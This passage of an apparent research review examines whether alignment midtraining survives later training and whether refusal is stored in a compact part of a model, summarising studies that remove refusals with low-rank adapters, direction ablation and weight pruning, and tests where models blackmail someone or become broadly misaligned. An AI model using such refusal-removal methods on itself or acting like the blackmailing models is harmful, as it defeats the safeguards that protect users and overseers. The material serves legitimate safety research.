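After supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, the Charter-midtrained version followed the Charter 40 per cent of the time and the control 20 per cent, according to the paper's full results, although its main text gives the difference as 34 points. After GRPO without reasoning before answering, the difference was only 8 points, and both versions preferred Coin. With reasoning, midtraining gave a moderate advantage before GRPO, and 256 steps of GRPO reduced it slightly.

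The first of these GRPO results is surprising because no training example favoured Coin. One possible explanation is that adding up prices is easier than applying the Charter's rules in order. The model would then get the reward more often when it compared prices, and training would reinforce that method.

In the version that reasoned, the model often used the Charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases it could only have seen in midtraining, and then chose the cheapest anyway. This looks like another overridden motive. But the researchers could not tell whether the model was ignoring some rules or failing to recall them, and failing to recall them would be closer to a loss of knowledge.

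### Why midtraining survived in other studies

Other work from 2026 found that the effects of training on alignment documents persist through later training. The results differ partly because that later training rarely contradicted the documents.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For one model, about 1 per cent of the pretraining and midtraining text described AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations. In tests that offered a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action, this model chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for a model trained on ordinary text. Adding this text only in midtraining gave most of the benefit.

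Both models then went through the same SFT, on about 4 billion tokens, and the same DPO. When a prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, their rates were 9 and 34 per cent. The good behaviour survived training on about 50,000 times as many tokens as the conflicting examples in the trading experiment contained. But the safety examples in this post-training mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests from users, whereas the documents concerned deception and power-seeking by AI, so there was little reason for the later training to change the behaviour that the test measured.

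Documents about AI behaving badly had a less durable effect. They raised the misalignment rate from 45 to 51 per cent before post-training, but afterwards that model was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. O'Brien, one of the researchers, also reports that documents about AI behaving well did not protect models from later fine-tuning on risky advice, which can cause broader misbehaviour. That test is closer to the trading experiment, because the later examples conflict with the earlier training.

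Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI behaving admirably. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent in a test that tempts the model to blackmail someone. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, during which alignment increased further. But alignment also increased in a model that had not seen the documents, so the reinforcement learning was itself improving alignment, as the documents had.

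OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained models about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 340 million tokens of the documents from Tice and colleagues. The models then went through SFT and RLVR on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training. Afterwards, models trained on documents about good AI behaviour still differed from those trained on documents about bad behaviour when given multiple-choice questions like those the documents were based on. In more realistic chats and agent tasks, the differences were small or inconsistent. It is unclear whether reinforcement learning removed a broader effect or whether the documents never had one.

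Model Spec Midtraining, which Li, Wichers and colleagues introduced in 2026, is the best comparison because it has been tested against opposing examples. It trains a model on documents that explain a specification of its values, then fine-tunes it on examples of the desired behaviour. Baines and colleagues reproduced it with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and measured harmful actions in simulated agent tasks:

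| Share of fine-tuning examples that opposed the specification | With midtraining | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 44% |
| 2% | 31% | 65% |

Opposing examples did considerable damage, but midtraining still made a difference of 34 points, compared with 38 before. With 20 per cent opposing examples, the midtrained model reached 67 per cent, the same as the original instruct model. Qwen3-32B was more resistant and did not reach its original rate until 80 per cent of the examples were opposing. The other examples probably account for some of the difference from the trading experiment, because they supported the specification here, while the ambiguous assignments there supported neither motive.

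The reproduction also tested whether midtraining changes what a model learns from later examples or simply has an effect of its own. The researchers used documents that linked a liking for cream cheese to either affordability or America, followed by examples of the liking itself. For a trait T, such as favouring affordable things, they calculated

[T(both) − T(examples only)] − [T(documents only) − T(neither)]

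A positive value means the documents had more effect when the examples followed them. Across six models and two traits, six of the twelve values were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Midtraining does not reliably control how a model interprets ambiguous examples, even when nothing opposes it.

These studies suggest that the direction of later training matters more than the number of tokens. But the studies also used different models, documents and tests, so they don't isolate the effect of direction.

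### When midtraining leaves less to undo

Midtraining can also do part of the work that developers would otherwise leave to fine-tuning. In their study of midtraining, Liu and colleagues pretrained models with 70 million to 1 billion weights, with and without midtraining. They then fine-tuned the models and measured both the loss on the new task and the increase in loss on ordinary web text. For small enough training steps, they derive this limit on the increase:

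increase in web loss ≤ −η × Σ(g_web · g_task) + Lη × (starting task loss − lowest possible task loss)

Here g_web and g_task are the gradients of the two losses at each step, η is the step size and L is an upper bound on the curvature of the web loss. The first term lowers the limit when the same weight change reduces both losses. Midtraining can make the second term smaller by improving the model's performance on the task before fine-tuning begins.

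In the largest model, midtraining on code reduced the loss after fine-tuning on Python from 2.174 to 1.888, while midtraining on mathematics made no difference. In the code experiments, fine-tuning also changed the final layer's activations less if the model had been midtrained. The fine-tuned models ended up with similar activations with or without midtraining, so midtraining had apparently already made part of the change.

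Liu and colleagues' result implies that if midtraining has already moved a model towards its final behaviour, the fine-tuning that follows may be easier to undo, but undoing it will achieve less. For example, an adapter that perfectly reversed Olmo 3's post-training would leave in place whatever the model had learned from the instructions and reasoning traces in its midtraining data. Liu and colleagues did not study reinforcement learning or try to reverse any training.

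## What reversal shows about where alignment behaviour is stored

Cheap adapter fine-tuning has removed refusals from released chat models, according to work that Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) cite in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. Results like this suggest a tempting argument about where alignment is located:

1. An adapter with very few parameters removed the behaviour.
2. Such a small change could not have removed something spread through the whole network.
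3. The behaviour was therefore stored in a small part of the network, probably the part that the adapter changed.

The second step is wrong because a rank-1 adapter can stop a behaviour that many layers produce together. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers read. Suppose a model refuses whenever the component of this total along some direction exceeds 5, and each of its 40 layers adds 0.25 to that component in response to a harmful request. The component reaches 10, so the model refuses. A rank-1 adapter that adds −6 lowers it to 4, and the refusals stop, although all 40 layers still contribute as before.

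The adapter in this example outweighs the behaviour. An adapter could also switch the behaviour off by raising the threshold from 5 to 11, or bypass it by changing an early layer so that later ones no longer respond to the request. If the layers' outputs don't depend on one another, the outweighing adapter works equally well in layer 7 or layer 30, so its position doesn't show where the refusals came from. Similarly, the adapter in gpt-oss-20b-base reportedly changed only three layers, but this doesn't show that those layers contained the assistant behaviour.

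### Changing a behaviour without finding it

Research on factual knowledge had already shown that an edit can work somewhere other than where the model stores the fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing to locate 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. For example, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city of the Space Needle. Adding noise to the name "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then copy the activations of a few layers from the clean run into the noisy one. If the probability recovers, those layers carried information about the fact.

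Next, they replaced each fact with a false one by making a rank-1 change to a single MLP matrix. In the method's default layer, this closed 99 per cent of the gap between the false answer's original probability and 1, and in every other layer they tested except the last, it closed more than 96 per cent. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised that only to 94.8 per cent.

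When nearly every edit succeeds, tracing has little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and tasks, including erasing a fact, the task closest to reversal. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation in edit success on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The researchers suggest that a change in one layer can override information that accumulates across several others.

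In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train GPT-2 medium, a small model with 24 layers, to write less toxic text. On prompts chosen to provoke toxicity, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Some of the model's MLP units promote toxic words whenever they are active. DPO left these units almost unchanged, so the model kept its capacity to produce toxic text. The training instead made tiny changes across the earlier layers, which together shifted the residual stream so that the toxic units were less active.

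Lee and colleagues then returned the toxicity score to 0.458 by making a small change to the weights of some of the toxic units. DPO had barely changed these units, and its own changes remained in place across the other layers. The reversal therefore helped locate the old behaviour, but it does not show that the alignment was stored in the weights the researchers changed.

The reversal didn't restore the earlier model. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 21.7 to 23.3 during DPO and stayed at 23.3 after the reversal. GPT-2 is an old model and toxicity is a different behaviour from refusal, so newer models may differ, but one clear counterexample is enough to refute the general argument.

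### Evidence for a compact store

The best-known evidence that refusal is compact comes from activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) identified one direction in each chat model that appeared to control refusal. Removing it from the activations greatly reduced refusals on 100 harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. The researchers concluded that the direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

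The refusal direction is compact only in that it is one dimension out of thousands. Arditi and colleagues removed it at every layer and token position, and weights throughout the network may help produce it. A single refusal direction in the activations is therefore compatible with refusal training that changed every layer.

Later work found more than one such direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of vague questions and of questions that treat the model as a person. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any one of them to Gemma 2 9B made it refuse at least 92 per cent of the requests it should refuse and at least 93 per cent of harmless ones. The refusals differed mainly in wording. Showing that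 a direction produces refusal is therefore not enough to identify where refusal is stored.

Removing the directions gave different results. On a shared set of harmful requests, removing any one of the 11 directions stopped at most 14 per cent of Gemma's refusals, while removing a single direction calculated from all 11 kinds stopped 81 per cent. Joad and colleagues interpret this as a shared core with more specialised parts around it. However, they also report that removing the general safety direction made safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the shared set, where removing it stopped 1.8 per cent of refusals.

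*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two further complications. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, and found that a model can still represent a request as harmful after a prompt has suppressed the refusal. Similarly, the model in the trading experiment retained its knowledge of the Charter after losing the motive to follow it.

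Some of the mechanism behind refusal may also form during pretraining, before alignment training. Joad and colleagues cite evidence that base models already refuse some harmful requests, and that refusal directions taken from instruct models also work in base models. Alignment training may then mostly strengthen this existing mechanism, in which case a perfect reversal would leave the original mechanism in place.

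Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for compact regions in the weights of Llama 2 Chat. They identified the parts that mattered most for refusing, then excluded those that also mattered for ordinary instructions. This left about 3 per cent of the individual weights, or about 2.5 per cent of the ranks. Removing them stopped most refusals but had little effect on six general tests. In one case, removing only six directions per matrix left accuracy unchanged at 58 per cent, but the model stopped refusing 71 per cent of harmful requests in ordinary use.

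In the same experiments, however, accuracy fell from 58 to 38 per cent when the researchers removed only the most important direction for safety, without first excluding anything useful for other tasks. That direction was therefore also important for those tasks.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether freezing the safety-critical weights would preserve refusals during further training. Without freezing, the model failed to refuse 53 per cent of harmful requests after a very short fine-tune and 94 per cent after a longer one. With 67 per cent of all weights frozen, starting with the most safety-critical, the rates were 23 and 89 per cent. The model could evidently lose almost all its refusals while the weights identified as critical stayed unchanged. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the old mechanism, much as DPO did in GPT-2.

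Very low-rank changes can also produce misalignment. In 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reported that a single rank-1 adapter trained on narrowly harmful data could make a model misaligned on unrelated topics. In a companion study, Soligo, Turner and colleagues used nine rank-1 adapters to misalign a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. They extracted a misalignment direction from one model's activations and used it to suppress misalignment in others with larger adapters and different training data.

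This transfer suggests that the separate training runs converged on a similar representation, possibly one already in the original model. The rank-1 adapter may only activate a much larger mechanism elsewhere in the model, so the transfer doesn't show that the misaligned behaviour can be stored in the adapter alone.

### Safety training that was low-rank by construction

The rank of a weight update depends on how developers trained the model as well as on what it learned, so the success of several recent studies in training models to refuse using LoRA does not show that refusal is a low-rank behaviour. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, added refusal training to three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Rank-1 adapters made the models about as safe as full-weight training did and preserved more of their reasoning ability.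 In the 14-billion-weight model, the full-weight update produced much the same refusals as the rank-1 update, but had a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers.

The method did not work for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model without long reasoning, because LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and other abilities. Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain this with a theorem about linear models. When the adapter's rank r is at least as large as the rank r_safety that the new task needs, and leaving out a small error term,

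loss on old task ≤ C × (r − r_safety) / d

where d is the stable rank of the weights that solve the old task and C is a constant. By this account, an adapter does damage when it has rank to spare and the old ability depends on only a few directions. The researchers suggest that instruction following uses fewer directions than reasoning.

This explanation is doubtful. An adapter of rank 1, the size they recommend, has no spare rank, so the theorem would predict almost no damage. The failed model was also much smaller than the others. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) showed that LoRA safety training worked on larger instruction-tuned models. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the success rate of one set of attacks from 18.3 to 0.5 per cent, while the MMLU score fell only from 54.5 to 53.5. Full training on the same data almost eliminated successful attacks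 but lowered MMLU to 9.3, and the model often refused harmless requests.

Mou and colleagues attribute LoRA's advantage to the geometry of its updates. In each matrix, they compared the update's eight strongest input directions with those of the original weights. The largest cosine was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full training. They conclude that LoRA puts safety in a low-rank subspace almost perpendicular to the one that supports the model's existing abilities.

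The comparison gives little reason to think that safety itself is stored in a separate place, because the same refusal data produced a nearly perpendicular update with one method and an overlapping update with the other. An untrained adapter would also have similarly low overlap, because LoRA's A matrix starts with random values. The largest cosine between two random sets of eight directions in 4096 dimensions would be about 0.04, and the largest across 200 such matrices would be about 0.06. Training made some difference, since adapters for finance and code overlapped more with the original directions than the safety adapter did.

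The LoRA updates also had larger norms than the full-training updates in most layers. An adapter with few parameters can therefore change the weights a lot, which is another reason to doubt arguments based on an adapter's small size.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, tried to give the adapter suitable directions from the start. Their method, SAILS, uses a sparse autoencoder, which represents activations as a long list of features with only a few active at once. SAILS selects features that differ between safe and unsafe responses and initialises LoRA's B matrix with their directions. With SAILS training only 0.19 per cent of its parameters, Gemma 2 9B gave safe responses to 99.6 per cent of test prompts, compared with 92.4 per cent for ordinary LoRA and 92.2 per cent for full training.

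The selected directions may well be useful, but ordinary LoRA starts with B at zero, so the two methods also differ in the size of their starting values. Starting B from random directions of the same size would separate the effect of direction from the effect of size.

The choice of layer mattered much less than the choice of method. Wang and colleagues targeted different layers of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26:

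| Layers targeted | Safe responses |
|---|---|
| 5 | 95.4% |
| 15 | 95.4% |
| 20 | 96.2% |
| 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 96.8% |
| All 26 | 92.4% |
| Ordinary LoRA, for comparison | 87.6% |

They infer that safety features are concentrated in the middle and deeper layers. Their feature plots support this, but the behavioural results do so only weakly, because targeting layer 5 worked almost as well as targeting layer 20.

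### Evidence against a separate safety subspace

Ponkshe and colleagues used the base and aligned versions of five Llama and Qwen models to test whether any subspace is specific to safety. For each weight matrix, they found the strongest output directions of the update from the base to the aligned model. They then trained the aligned model further, on mathematics problems or on harmful examples, and measured how much of each new update lay within those directions.

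Updates from harmful training and from mathematics training both had about the same share of their squared norm in the alignment directions as in random ones. If the alignment directions were specific to safety, the share should be larger for harmful training. The part of each update within these directions was still unusually effective, increasing usefulness after mathematics training and harmfulness after harmful training.

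The table shows a further test, in which the training data mixed mathematics with harmful examples. The researchers kept only the part of the update that lay within half of the available directions, either the strongest half of the alignment update or a random half. Accuracy is measured on GSM8K, and harm scores run from 1 to 5.

| Model | Accuracy, before → full update | Strongest half | Random half | Harm, before → full update | Strongest half | Random half |
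|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47% → 60% | 55% | 52% | 1.55 → 2.16 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61% → 73% | 65% | 64% | 1.47 → 1.99 | 1.69 | 1.57 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74% → 81% | 75% | 75% | 1.30 → 1.96 | 1.60 | 1.48 |

In the smallest model, the strongest directions carried more of both the accuracy and the harm. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that such directions matter for learning in general and have no special connection to safety. The largest model fits this conclusion less well, because its strongest directions carried more of the harm but no extra accuracy. But the differences are small, and that model had only 7 points of accuracy to gain.

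Deleting the part of the mixed update that lay within the alignment directions lowered accuracy faster than deleting random directions did, but lowered harmfulness at about the same rate. It therefore gave no selective protection against harm.

Next, the researchers compared the strongest directions of different updates. The largest overlap was between harmful training and mathematics training. If safety had its own subspace, alignment and harmful training should have overlapped the most, since they change safety in opposite ways. The result may partly reflect the design, because the harmful and mathematics updates started from the same aligned model and used the same kind of fine-tuning, while the alignment update came from an earlier stage. In models the researchers had trained for safety themselves, the safety update overlapped most with the mathematics update.

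The last test compared activations. Harmful and useful prompts produced activations in overlapping subspaces, and two sets of harmful prompts were not always more similar to each other than to the useful prompts. This doesn't rule out a refusal direction. Suppose activations for both kinds of prompt vary along the same 100 directions, but along one of them harmful prompts average +3 and useful prompts average −3. The subspaces overlap completely, yet the position along that one direction could separate the prompts almost perfectly.

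### Whether the two sides disagree

The studies mostly test different claims:

| Study | Claim tested | Low-rank by construction? |
|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | One direction in the activations controls refusal | Yes, they tested a single direction |
| Wei and colleagues | Some parts of the weights matter for refusal and little else | Partly, since they searched for small regions |
| Xue and Mirzasoleiman, Mou and colleagues, Wang and colleagues | A low-rank change is enough to teach refusal | Yes, they trained LoRAs |
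| Ponkshe and colleagues | The strongest directions of an alignment update are specific to safety | No |

The positive and negative results are largely compatible, because a model could have one direction that controls refusal, learn to refuse through a rank-1 adapter, and still have no weight directions that serve only safety.

In both weight-space studies, the strongest directions for safety are also strong for usefulness. Wei and colleagues excluded the useful directions and found a small remainder that affected mainly refusals, while Ponkshe and colleagues tested the strongest directions without excluding any. Repeating Ponkshe and colleagues' tests on such a remainder would show whether it is specific to safety.

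The LoRA studies can't establish that alignment is low-rank in a released model. Mou and colleagues report that each update has as many substantial singular values as the adapter's rank, but the product BA can't have more than that. The studies do show that a low-rank update can produce refusal, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to build or reverse a behaviour with little compute. Developers who trained all the weights may have produced refusal through a different kind of update. Ye and colleagues saw a loss of safety after dropping the smaller singular components of reinforcement-learning updates. This might suggest that alignment is more distributed, but they also amplified the top component, which could have caused the loss.

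### Controls that would make reversal evidence of location

An experiment on reversal would need at least four controls before its results could support a claim about location.

One control is to train adapters of equal size in other layers, tuning the learning rate separately for each. If an adapter in the middle layers reverses the behaviour and equally large adapters elsewhere fail, the behaviour probably depends on something in the middle layers. If they all succeed, the position of any one adapter doesn't show where the behaviour is stored. Xue and Mirzasoleiman ran a version of this test for safety training, with rank-1 adapters in 16 of a model's 48 layers. Adapters in the middle layers gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than those in the early or late layers. But the groups of layers overlapped (5–20, 17–32 and 25–40), and a worse balance could reflect more damage to reasoning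 rather than weaker control over refusal.

Another control would keep the adapter's singular values but replace its singular vectors with random ones, so that the change had the same rank and size. If the behaviour still disappeared, the original adapter might have worked by damaging the model generally. A more demanding version would train a new adapter confined to random directions. If that adapter also reversed the behaviour, it would mean that many subspaces can support the reversal. Joad and colleagues found that random features affected refusal much less than the features they had selected. This is good evidence that the selected directions matter, but it doesn't identify the weights that produce them.

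Relearning speed would help distinguish a behaviour that the adapter erased from one it only suppressed. If a model needs 1,000 examples to learn to refuse reliably for the first time, but a reversed model needs only 50, much of the original training has probably survived the reversal, as Huang and colleagues' relearning experiments also suggest. The best comparison is a model with the same post-training except for the refusal examples. A base model would also have to learn the chat format and how to follow instructions, which could make it slower for reasons unrelated to refusal.

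Researchers could also test whether a reversing adapter transfers between models. They would align two copies of the same base model in separate runs, fit an adapter to reverse one run, and add it unchanged to the other model. An adapter that cancelled only the details of one run should have little effect on the other model. If it reversed both, it would more likely be acting on a mechanism the two models shared, perhaps one already present in the base. Researchers could test this further by adding the adapter to the base model. If the base model then refused less often, the adapter would be suppressing refusal in general, and its success on the aligned models would not be evidence that it had found what alignment training added.
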